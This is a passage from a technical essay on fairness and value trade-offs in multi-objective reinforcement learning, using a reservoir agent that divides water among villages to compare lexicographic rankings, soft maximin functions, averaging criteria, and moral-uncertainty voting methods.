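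They prove by induction that suitable weights exist. By the argument above, two values can be combined into one reward, which can then be combined with a third value, and so on. To find the weights, they compute the hull, pick out the ethical policy and solve a linear programme, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The programme minimises the ethical policy's weighted score while requiring that policy to outscore every other policy on the hull by a small margin, with all weights positive and the weight on achievement fixed at 1.

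Their test uses a simulated car, with safety ranked above comfort and comfort above achievement. The car gains 14 in achievement for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step. It loses 10 in comfort for driving over a bumpy area and 10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian. The hull has 14 policies. The ethical one avoids all bumps and pedestrians and has an achievement return of 6, compared with 10 for the policy that maximises achievement alone. The programme returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the ethical policy.

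Safety thus has the highest rank but the lowest weight, which is consistent because the weights only have to make the ethical policy come first. That policy has no comfort or safety penalties, so its score is 6 whatever those two weights are, and nothing in the programme favours one sufficient pair over another. But the weights do not preserve the ranking among the remaining policies. If roadworks forced the car to choose between a bump and a pedestrian, it would lose 7.5 points for the bump and 5.5 for the pedestrian. An agent that divides water in a drought will often be unable to follow its ideal policy, so it would be safer to rank the values directly or to recompute the weights whenever conditions change.

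Recomputing can be slow. In a synthetic grid world with seven positions along each dimension, the method took about 6 seconds with four objectives and nearly five hours (17,272 seconds) with seven. Computing the hull took almost all of this time. If people change only the order of the values, they can reuse the existing hull, and the other two steps take a small fraction of a second.

### A softer kind of refusal

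Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose functions that make losses very expensive without ruling them out. The most successful is SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It transforms each component *x* and adds up the results:

- *f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0
- *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) if *x* is 0 or below

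Each further unit of gain adds less to the sum, while each further unit of loss subtracts more. The paper calls this a soft maximin because the lowest component tends to dominate the sum when it is well below zero.

Suppose we measure each village's benefit relative to a minimum of 4 units. A becomes (6, 5, −3), B becomes (4, 2, 0) and C becomes (1, 1, 1). Their scores are −15.35, 2.71 and 2.08, so B wins. With village 3 still at 1 unit, villages 1 and 2 would each need about 54,000 units for A to overtake B. Gains to those two villages would therefore almost never make up for village 3's shortfall, but this again depends on the units. If we record the same benefits in units ten times as large, A scores 0.526 and B scores 0.519, so A wins.

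Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an agent that first reaches a threshold on an "alignment" objective, such as not disturbing its surroundings, and then maximises its main reward. They used four small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent delivers bottles that it may drop, and dropped bottles break in only one of the two. In Doors, the agent should close the doors it opens. In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The scores include penalties for side effects that the agents never observed.

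| Task | SFELLA, during training | Threshold, during training | SFELLA, afterwards | Threshold, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA made fewer mistakes than the threshold while learning three of the tasks, and performed about as well in them by the end. In Sokoban it did much worse. An agent that always pushed the box into the corner scored −4, and one that always took the careful route scored 40, so SFELLA's average of 4.36 is consistent with only 19 of the 100 runs having learned the careful route. When the researchers multiplied the alignment reward by 10, SFELLA also scored 40. The threshold was already tuned to these tasks. When they divided the alignment reward by 10, SFELLA scored higher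 than the threshold in Doors (43 to 25) but lower in the breakable bottles task (16.0 to 27.6). Both methods need calibration, and the results do not support the researchers' prediction that SFELLA would handle changes of scale better.

They also tested SFELLA on a foraging task in which an agent moves between a source of food and a source of drink, and collecting one uses up some of the other. An agent that maximised the plain sum settled on a single resource. SFELLA balanced the two about as well as an older function called MORE, which also penalises losses exponentially but barely responds to gains.

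The researchers then added gold, which is never used up. When gold was worth as much per visit as food, SFELLA collected no more of it than MORE did. When they made gold 16 times as valuable, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on it, compared with about 40 for MORE, and SFELLA had slightly less food and drink as a result. The researchers count this responsiveness as an advantage, which it is if food and drink are merely useful. But if food and drink stand for two villages' basic needs, a minimum should prevent the agent from giving up a little of them for a lot of gold.

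### Can a tiny gain outweigh any loss?

Under a strict ranking, the smallest improvement in the first value outweighs any loss in the second. Suppose the reservoir agent puts equity first and can produce either (5, 5, 5) or (10, 10, 9.9). Equity is 1 in the first outcome and 0.998 in the second, so the agent chooses (5, 5, 5). It roughly halves every village's benefit to gain 0.002 in equity.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends strict priority for some instructions but accepts that such priorities are much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. It gives the example of a robot that refuses to drive to fetch a coffee because doing so would violate the higher-ranked requirement not to kill. Any car journey carries some risk of killing somebody, so a robot that ranks policies by the expected number of deaths should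 refuse every such errand.

The agent could instead ignore small differences. The planning algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action within a small slack, ε, of the best on one objective before it compares them on the next. With a slack of 0.01 on equity, the reservoir agent would choose (10, 10, 9.9). But a slack can make the choice depend on options the agent would not choose. Suppose equity comes first with a slack of 0.16. When A, B and C are all available, the best equity is 1.00, so B and C remain and B wins on total benefit. If C becomes impossible, the best equity is B's 0.85, so A also remains and wins on total benefit, which cuts village 3's share from 4 units to 1.

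The objection is weakest against values that an agent can satisfy completely. The simulated car can avoid every pedestrian, and once it does, it can choose among the remaining options by comfort and speed. But an agent can nearly always raise total benefit or equity a little further, so the lower-ranked values may never affect its choice. Setting a threshold for such a value makes it one that the agent can satisfy.

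### Does a threshold create a cliff?

With a minimum of 4 units, the agent prefers B, at (8, 6, 4), to (10, 9, 3.9). Villages 1 and 2 get 5 fewer units between them so that village 3 can get the 0.1 units it needs to reach the minimum. Just above the minimum, another 0.1 units would have no special importance. Smith and colleagues add that designers may be unable to specify the right threshold in advance, and that a priority which declines gradually may fit people's values better than one that suddenly disappears. SFELLA would choose (10, 9, 3.9), which it scores at 3.63, over B, which it scores at 2.71.

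Sufficientarians, who think the most important thing is that everyone has enough, can reply that some thresholds are real. If a village needs 4 units of water for drinking and washing, people go without when it receives 3.9. The reply is much weaker for irrigation, where a little less water usually means a slightly smaller harvest. The case for a threshold therefore depends on what the water is for, and a designer who cannot say what changes at 4 units has little reason to set one there.

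A sufficientarian can also make the threshold less abrupt by measuring how far people fall short instead of counting how many do. Suppose a village has enough at 4. Then (4, 4, 0) is better than (3.9, 3.9, 3.9) if we count the villages that have enough, but much worse if we add up the shortfalls, which total 4 in the first outcome and 0.3 in the second.

Another complaint is that once everybody has the minimum of 4 units, maximising the total favours (30, 4, 4) over (12, 12, 12). Some sufficientarians accept this, since nobody lacks anything essential. Those who do not can still put the minimum first but replace the total with another rule, such as Nash welfare, which would choose (12, 12, 12).

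### What if there is not enough for the minimum?

Suppose three villages each need at least 4 units of benefit, but a severe drought leaves only 10 to divide. No division can then satisfy a constraint that every village gets its minimum. The penalty λ for the village that falls short keeps rising, and the training never settles. The 2021 and 2022 versions of ethical embedding also lose their guarantee if the norms require every village to get its minimum.

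A thresholded ranking still gives an answer in the drought. Tercan and Prabhu describe a simple procedure that imposes the most important constraint, then adds the next, and continues until they cannot all be met. Taking the villages in numerical order gives (4, 4, 2). The order makes no difference while every minimum is attainable, so a designer may not give it much thought, but in the drought it means that village 3 bears the whole shortage.

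Dropping the order can be worse. Tercan and Prabhu mention an earlier method by Uchibe and Doya that, when it cannot find an improvement compatible with all the constraints, ignores the most violated ones. For the reservoir, those would be the constraints of the villages furthest below their minimum.

An agent may also stop acting. When the thresholded agent in the bottle task was carrying two bottles, it could not put one down, and every step towards the destination risked dropping one. Early in training it sometimes stayed where it was. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its rule blocks the action with the highest plain sum and the agent has no other workable plan. An agent managing a reservoir could call the water authority before the villages' tanks run dry.

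The person who answers still needs a view about shortages. A sufficientarian who thinks that falling slightly short is nearly as bad as falling far short will want as many villages as possible to reach 4 units, and might draw lots to decide which one does not. If the harm grows with the shortfall, minimizing the largest shortfall is fairer, and this gives each village 3⅓ units. The designer can do this by replacing the three separate minimums with a single first objective, which is to maximize the benefit of the worst-off village until it reaches 4 units. In a normal year the agent would still choose B.

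## Should fairness hold on average or in every episode?

In the village example, each policy has had the same result every year. Real rainfall varies, and an agent may also choose at random, so one policy can divide the water differently in each episode. To judge such a policy, a designer has to decide when to average. If **G** is the vector of returns in one episode, *W* is the welfare function and E stands for the average over episodes, there are two options:

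- The welfare of the average outcome is *W*(E[**G**]). We average the returns first and then apply the welfare function. Researchers call this criterion scalarised expected returns, or SER.
- The average of per-episode welfare is E[*W*(**G**)]. We apply the welfare function to each episode and then average the scores. Researchers call this criterion expected scalarised returns, or ESR.

Averaging before or after calculating welfare makes no difference if welfare is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, or if every episode ends the same way. Otherwise, the order can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the agent serves two villages and tosses a coin each year to decide which gets 10 units and which gets nothing. The average outcome is (5, 5), with a Nash welfare of 5. But every year ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with a Nash welfare of 0, so the average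 per-episode welfare is 0. A policy that produces (4, 4) every year has a welfare of 4 under both methods. An agent that maximises the welfare of the average outcome therefore tosses the coin, while one that maximises average per-episode welfare chooses the steady supply.

The Gini rule with weights 0.7 and 0.3 produces the same reversal, since averaging first again gives the coin toss a higher score. Fan and colleagues point out that the average of per-episode welfare can never exceed the welfare of the average outcome if the welfare function is concave, meaning that it scores a mixture of two outcomes at least as high as the average of their separate scores. Nash welfare, maximin and the Gini rule are all concave.

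### A fair chance or a fair result?

Economists and philosophers have debated a version of this choice since the 1960s. Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum requires the overall ranking of lotteries to satisfy independence. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to what independence implies when two people have equal claims to something only one can have.

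Suppose two villages have equal needs, and a tanker load that can't be split is worth 10 units to whichever village receives it. The outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) are then equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the load is no better than giving it to village 1. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both villages a chance.

The table compares these two options with two others, using Nash welfare:

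| Option | Heads | Tails | Welfare of the average | Average of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village 1 always gets the load | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The coin decides which village gets it | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| The coin decides whether both get a load or neither does | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Both get a small, certain supply | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The welfare of the average outcome is higher when a coin toss decides who gets the load than when village 1 always gets it, which matches Diamond's view that the toss is better. But this criterion can't distinguish a toss that leaves one village with nothing from a toss after which the villages always fare alike. The average of per-episode welfare does distinguish them, but it ranks tossing for the load no higher than always giving it to village 1. Neither criterion is enough for someone who cares about both fair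 chances and fair results.

Each criterion also gives up a different part of Harsanyi's argument. The welfare of the average outcome violates independence. The average of per-episode welfare violates the Pareto condition, because it prefers (4, 4) to the coin toss for a single load even though each village can expect 5 units from the toss. (This assumes that the villages care only about their expected benefit.)

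John Broome's theory, as *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) summarises it, is that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a weighted lottery serves as a substitute, so a village whose claim is twice as strong as its rival's should have a two-thirds chance of getting the load. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome argues that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately explain when fairness requires random selection.

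On this theory, fairness is one consideration among several. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

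One reason to judge final distributions is that the village that loses the toss still goes without water, even though it had a chance of getting it. Adler and Sanchirico defend this approach in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. According to *Welfare-Based Ex Post Egalitarianism* (2007), they think a policymaker should care about how equal people's actual well-being is likely to be, as well as how equal their prospects are.

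Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue directly against the Pareto condition. They consider choices in which one option has a slightly lower expected value for everyone but leaves the people who end up worst off much better off. Their real example is a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force about mammograms. Applied to the villages, the argument runs as follows:

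1. Before the toss, the operator does not know which village will lose, but knows that one will.
2. If the operator knew the result would be (10, 0), they would prefer (4, 4). If they knew it would be (0, 10), they would also prefer (4, 4).
3. An operator who would prefer (4, 4) whatever they learned should prefer it now.

This is a strong argument for the steady supply, but it does not answer Diamond's original objection. With full information, an impartial operator has no preference between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so by this argument the toss and favouritism are equally good. Diamond's defenders can reply that the toss was fair because village 2 could have won, which full information leaves out.

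A lack of alternatives can also weaken the case for judging results. Saunders observes that when only one person can have a good, the only way to ensure equal outcomes seems to be to give it to no one, which is levelling down again. Per-episode Nash welfare is 0 whether one person gets the whole load (10, 0) or it is wasted (0, 0).

Judging prospects causes a different problem for an agent that replans. Suppose the coin favours village 1 and the agent recalculates before delivering. Giving the load to village 1 now scores 0, while a fresh toss scores 5, so the agent would keep tossing forever. To avoid this, it has to remember that village 2 has already had its chance. People change their minds in a similar way. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects most often chose the option with fair chances before the uncertainty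 was settled, then switched to the option with the fairer result afterwards.

### Can a good year make up for a bad one?

MORL researchers also disagree about whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare, the average of per-episode welfare, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that this cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is non-linear, and that designers must instead maximise the welfare of expected returns.

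The two criteria differ because the welfare rule is non-linear, but that is no reason to prefer either. If the rule is concave, a policy whose welfare averages 4 per episode also has an average outcome worth at least 4. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy whose average outcome is worth 5 may score 0 in every episode.

A better argument for averaging first is that judging each year separately misses the fact that the same village always comes second. Suppose village 1 gets 10 units and village 2 gets 5 every year. If a coin toss decided each year who got the larger share, per-episode Nash welfare would stay at 7.07, because a symmetric rule gives (10, 5) and (5, 10) the same score. The welfare of the average outcome would rise from 7.07 to 7.5.

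Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, think the task determines whether an agent should judge each episode separately or average the outcomes first. A patient choosing a treatment cares about their own result, not the average over all patients, so each episode should be judged separately. A logistics company that makes many deliveries cares about average delivery time and fuel use, so it can average first.

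Whether fairness should hold on average or in every episode depends, for the reservoir, on what the water is for. If a village irrigates crops and can save money from a good harvest, a good year may well make up for a bad one. But if it needs the water for drinking, extra water next year does not help the people who went without.

The answer also depends on what the designer counts as an episode. Suppose an episode lasts two years instead of one, and the agent gives 10 units to each village in turn. Every episode now ends in (10, 10), with a Nash welfare of 10, while the steady supply produces (8, 8) and scores 8. Per-episode welfare now favours taking turns, although the villages' experience each year is the same as before. A coin toss each year would still do worse than the steady supply. The same village would win twice in half of the episodes, which would score 0, so the average would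 be 5.

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about repeated lotteries. Le Blevennec's *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (2023) responds to Gerard Vong, who argues that Broome's lotteries can be unfair in cases that extend over time because they are based on only a single moment. A village that lost last year's toss might reasonably ask for better odds this year.

Agents can also face long waits even when their totals are equal over a long period. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which several learning agents repeatedly compete for one resource. With five agents, the learners divided the total reward slightly more equally than players who moved at random, scoring 0.963 against 0.954 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards. But they were worse at taking turns, scoring 0.059 against the random players'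 0.243 on a scale where 1 means perfect rotation.

### Steering a trained agent towards fairness

The inference-time study is about agents that somebody has already trained to maximise a total. Retraining them for each new idea of fairness would be expensive, so the researchers leave the trained network unchanged and add a second, smaller one called QFair:

1. They run the trained agent, with a few random actions mixed in, and record every component of the reward.
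2. For each step, they calculate how much the reward **r** increases the Gini welfare φ of the running totals **R**, which is φ(**R** + **r**) − φ(**R**).
3. They train QFair to predict, from the current state and the running totals, how much welfare each action will add by the end of the episode.
4. When the agent is in use, they rescale QFair's predictions, multiply them by a number λ and add them to the agent's own scores for the actions. They then convert the results into probabilities. At λ = 0 the agent behaves as before, and a larger λ gives fairness more influence.

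The increases in step 2 add up to the welfare of the episode's final totals. QFair therefore learns to predict the average of per-episode welfare, which is the criterion the paper argues against. The paper treats this average as equivalent to the welfare of the average outcome, but the two can differ when results vary between episodes. The researchers evaluate their agents by averaging returns across episodes and then computing welfare. For the coin-tossing policy, the Gini rule above would give a training target of 3 and an evaluation score of 5.

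One of their tests, Harvest-Regrow, uses a ten-by-ten grid with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat. Melons are worth more but regrow slowly, wheat is worth less but regrows quickly, and the yield of berries varies by chance. Each crop has its own component of the reward. For each of three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), the researchers compared the original agent, the same agent steered by QFair, and an agent trained from the start on Gini welfare, using five random seeds. The last column shows variation between crops, and is close to 1 when one crop provides almost everything.

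| Agent | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 1.00 |
| PPO, steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 0.88 |
| PPO, trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 | 203 | 0.28 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 | 1.00 |
| A2C, steered | 695 | 0.02 | 625 | 0.92 |
| A2C, trained on Gini welfare | 614 | 0.00 | 613 | 1.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 | 0.95 |
| DQN, steered | 639 | 0.22 | 574 | 0.93 |
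| DQN, trained on Gini welfare | 619 | 0.05 | 559 | 0.87 |

Steering increased the total and reduced the variation in all three cases, and the researchers conclude that it improves fairness without sacrificing efficiency. The original agents were meant to maximise the total, so the increase shows that they had not learned to do this very well. But the steered agents still got about 90% of their reward from a single crop, while the lowest crop stayed near zero. If the crops were four villages, at least one would still have almost nothing. Only PPO trained on Gini welfare gave every crop a substantial amount, and its total was 31% lower than the original agent's.

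QFair's effect may be limited because its predictions assume that the agent will keep acting much as it did before, which may give the agent little reason to walk to a distant patch and start harvesting there. Steering worked better in the conservation task with otters and abalone, where the steered agents achieved the highest minimum populations of all the agents tested.

### What per-episode fairness costs

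Fan and colleagues show how much worse an agent can do if it keeps no record of what each party has received. In a version with three villages, one village picked at random first receives 1 unit, and the agent must then give 1 unit each to two villages of its choice. An agent that remembers which village received the first unit gives to the other two, so the outcome is always (1, 1, 1), with a Nash welfare of 1. An agent without memory has to guess which village to leave out. It is right a third of the time, and otherwise some village gets nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so its average is 1/3. With *n* villages the average falls to 1/*n*.

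If the agent without memory leaves out a village at random, each village still receives 1 unit on average. The welfare of the average outcome is therefore 1, the same as for the agent with memory. In this example, memory is necessary only because we require fairness in every episode.

Running totals may not be enough. Vamplew and colleagues point out that if rewards are discounted, the agent also needs to know how much time has passed, since the same future delivery counts for less later in the episode. Tracking all this information multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite Kumar and Yeoh, who found that keeping a perfect record of past allocations makes the number of states grow without limit as the task gets longer. Kumar and Yeoh suggest giving older allocations gradually less weight, which keeps learning manageable but makes the agent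 slowly forget old disadvantages.

#### When averages mislead the learner

Even with a good memory, an agent can learn the wrong values. Many MORL versions of Q-learning store an average vector of returns for each action and apply the welfare function to that average. For the coin toss, the learner stores (5, 5), which has a Nash welfare of 5. It therefore prefers the coin toss to a steady (4, 4), even if the designer wanted fairness every year. Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value-function interference.

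In their own example, the learner errs in the other direction. The utility is twice the first component minus the product of the other two. One action produces (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both are worth 9. Their average is (7, −3, −3), which is worth 5. A second action always produces (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. The learner therefore prefers the second action, although the first is better in every episode. The researchers ran 100 trials at each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or lower, all but one trial ended with the wrong action.

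Interference can occur even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose an early choice leads to a state where the agent can choose either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1). Because the two are equally good, a standard learner picks between them at random, and the value it stores for the early choice drifts towards their misleading average. Breaking ties the same way every time reduced the number of trials with wrong results by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials, but did not eliminate them. The agent's preferred action can also change while it is learning, which has a similar effect.

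Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning stores average vectors too. After an action *a* in state *s* brings a reward **r** and leads to state *s*′, it updates its estimate **Q** as follows:

**Q**(*s*, *a*) ← **Q**(*s*, *a*) + α[**r** + γ**Q**(*s*′, *a*\*) − **Q**(*s*, *a*)].

Here α is the learning rate and *a*\* is the next action whose estimated future rewards have the highest welfare. The algorithm leaves past rewards out of this update and uses them only when choosing an action. Its estimates therefore describe what an agent without memory would receive from then on. Leaving past rewards out of the update keeps the table small. In the taxi task, using them to choose actions still led to higher Nash welfare and a higher total than using the same table without them.

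The researchers also present a proof that the estimates converge, but it does not cover ties. Suppose the next state offers (1, 4) or (4, 1), which both have a Nash welfare of 2. A tiny change in either estimate can switch *a*\*, so the update's target jumps from one vector to the other. The proof requires small differences between estimates to shrink with each update, but here a small difference grows.

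One solution is QFair's training method, which uses the change in welfare as the reward and includes the running totals in the state. The learner then stores an average of welfare instead of the welfare of an average, so ordinary algorithms work again. However, this increases the number of states.

#### Why the best policy is hard to find

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising per-episode Nash welfare is hard even in a small, fully known environment where nothing happens by chance. They show that an efficient method for doing so would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard, which is dividing indivisible items among people to maximise Nash welfare. Any such problem can be rewritten as a task for an agent:

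1. Each item becomes a state, and the agent visits the states in order.
2. In each state, the agent has one action for each person, which gives that person the item.
3. The reward is the item's value to that person, recorded in their component, and 0 in the others.

At the end of the episode, the return vector lists the value of each person's items. A policy that comes close to the highest Nash welfare therefore gives an equally good division of the items. The item problem is APX-hard, which means that approximating the best solution beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, so the agent's problem is at least as hard. With 20 tanker loads and three villages, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the loads.

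Maximising the Nash welfare of the average outcome is much easier. If the agent gives village 1 a load with probability one half, village 1 receives half a load on average. Randomising in effect makes the loads divisible, and Fan and colleagues note that an algorithm can find the best randomised policy efficiently. Their hardness result concerns the worst case, and they leave open how good an approximation an efficient algorithm could guarantee.

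### Equal averages, different worst episodes

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether the order of averaging changes what agents do. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, fights and makes tools. The study is about obeying limits, not sharing things out, but the same question arises, because an agent with few violations on average may commit most of them in a few bad episodes. The researchers set up three dilemmas:

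- **No Killing.** Cows, bats and snails are an easy source of food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability.** The agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation. An agent without ethical training took about 5 units too many.
- **Proportional Force.** Killing a hostile creature that was more than 5 tiles away is a violation.

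They trained agents in four ways:

- **Penalties.** The agent loses 10 points for each violation. In some versions the episode also ends, either at the first violation or at the fourth.
- **Weighted sum.** The agent maximises a weighted sum of the game reward and the ethical penalty, with the ethical weight ranging from 0.1 to 10.
- **Average limit.** The agent must keep its average number of violations per episode below a limit, which ranges from 0.5 to 4. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty during training.
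- **Per-episode limit.** The agent maximises the average of a score that it receives for each whole episode.

For an episode with a game return *R* and *v* violations, the per-episode score is

*u* = σ(12(*k* + 0.5 − *v*)) × *R* − *cv*,

where *k* is the number of violations allowed, *c* is a charge for each violation, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. Suppose *k* = 1, *c* = 1 and the game return is 34. An episode with one violation scores about 32.9, but an episode with two scores about −1.9. No number of good episodes changes the score of a bad one.

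Each agent trained for a billion steps, with three random seeds per setting. The researchers then tested all the agents in the same way, counting every violation without penalising it or ending the episode.

The four methods had indistinguishable average results. In No Killing, the agent without ethical training had a mean return of 37.05, and almost eliminating violations lowered the mean return by 5 to 6 points with every method. All four methods fell on the same curve when mean return was plotted against mean violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, because both axes show averages, and an average can be the same whether violations are spread evenly or concentrated in a few episodes.

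The differences appeared when they compared individual episodes. The table shows three No Killing agents with similar mean returns, each tested on about 2,400 episodes:

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
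| Weighted sum, ethical weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent had a higher return partly because it broke the rule more often, at 0.0030 violations per step against 0.0017 for the agent with the per-episode limit. Some of the difference in their worst episodes therefore comes from the weighted-sum agent's higher average violation rate. The agent with the average limit is a closer match, at 0.0016 violations per step, and the agent with the per-episode limit did only slightly better than it.

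The agent with the per-episode limit could also see its running totals, which might have given it an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. At a return of 32.5, their worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.12 violations, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent at 32.9. The extra information made little difference, which suggests that the per-episode agent's advantage came from its training objective.

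Allowing more violations brought no benefit. As the per-episode limit rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the mean return fell from 34.15 to 34.00 to 33.24, while the average in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10.

In Sustainability, the gap between the two kinds of limit was much larger. At a mean return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode limit, and 10% of all episodes had more than one. With the average limit, those figures were 3.73 and 55%. But this evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. One of the three seeds collapsed, and a single weighted-sum setting had the best average results in this range. The charge of 1 per violation was also close to the value of the extra wood, about 1.1, so the agent had little reason to use the one violation it was allowed.

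Proportional Force revealed almost nothing about the limits, because even the agent without ethical training hardly ever attacked from a distance. It did expose a weakness in a variant that learned its per-episode score from examples ranked by the researchers' rule. No example contained more than one violation, and the learned score rated three violations as better than one.

Singh and colleagues argue that good behaviour in one episode does not undo harm in another, whereas for limits on things like power or bandwidth, only long-run use matters. Killing an animal is clearly a harm of the first kind. The wood limit is harder to classify, because a real forest might recover from a year of heavy cutting if the agent took less over the next few years. Whether cutting 5 units over the limit one year and 5 under it the next should count as a violation depends on how fast the trees grow.

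## Who should set the trade-off when people or moral theories disagree?

We can measure how fast a forest grows back or how much water a canal loses, but not whether policy B, at (8, 6, 4), is better than policy A, at (10, 9, 1). Two people may agree on every figure and still rank the policies differently because one cares more about total benefit and the other about equality. A designer can at least ask each of them how much of one value they would give up for the other.

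Disagreement between moral theories is harder to handle. A utilitarian scores a policy by its total benefit, while a follower of Rawls scores it by how the worst-off village fares. We have no way to tell how many points on one scale equal a point on the other. A designer working alone has the same problem if they are unsure which theory is right.

### Values without a common measure

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that people have many goals, that these goals can conflict and that no single measure ranks them all. Philosophers call this view value pluralism, and they call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. We can often still compare options that involve incommensurable values. Most people would give up a little water to make the shares much more equal, although they couldn't say what a unit of equality is worth.

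The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a water official can't decide between policies A and B. If the two were equally good, an extra 0.1 units for each village under A would make A better. But the official may still be unable to decide, which suggests that the policies were not equally good. An agent that gives every policy a score can't represent this hesitation, because the slightest improvement breaks a tie.

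William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) examines the related problem of how to act when we don't know which moral theory is true. They start from a person's credences, which are degrees of belief in each theory, expressed as probabilities that add up to 1. Each theory assigns every option a choiceworthiness, a measure of how strongly the theory favours it. If the theories share a scale, a natural rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence.

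Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, brought this idea to learning agents. If the scale is shared, an ordinary algorithm is enough, because the reward for an action is just

*R* = *C*₁*W*₁ + *C*₂*W*₂ + ...,

where *Cᵢ* is the credence in theory *i* and *Wᵢ* is the choiceworthiness that it assigns to the action. But suppose a designer has a credence of one half in the utilitarian theory, which scores a policy by its total benefit, and one half in a theory that scores it by the worst-off village's benefit. The table shows the expected choiceworthiness of each policy for three scales of the second theory:

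| Points per unit of the worst-off village's benefit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **10.05** | 9.20 | 7.75 |
| 1 | 10.5 | **11.0** | 10.0 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 29.0 | **32.5** |

The second theory ranks the policies in the same order in every row, yet a different policy comes out best overall in each. The weights on total benefit and equity also depended on units, but an engineer can convert fractions into per cent, whereas no such conversion exists between two moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence rather than its scale, a principle they call proportional say.

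### Letting theories bid for actions

The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same voting budget for an episode. At every step, each theory votes for or against each available action, and every vote uses up part of its budget. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total. During training, a separate neural network for each theory learns to cast the votes that best serve that theory. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no voter can do better by changing only its own strategy, and not to Nash welfare.

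Credence scales a theory's votes, not its budget. Ecoffet and Lehman show that if credence scales the budget instead, dividing a theory into versions can change which side wins. Suppose a vote of size *v* uses up *v*² of the budget, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, which judges actions by rules. The theories can cast votes of √0.6 = 0.77 and √0.4 = 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If a philosopher then divides deontology into two versions that agree about this case, with a credence of 0.2 each, their votes add up to 2√0.2 = 0.89 and deontology wins.

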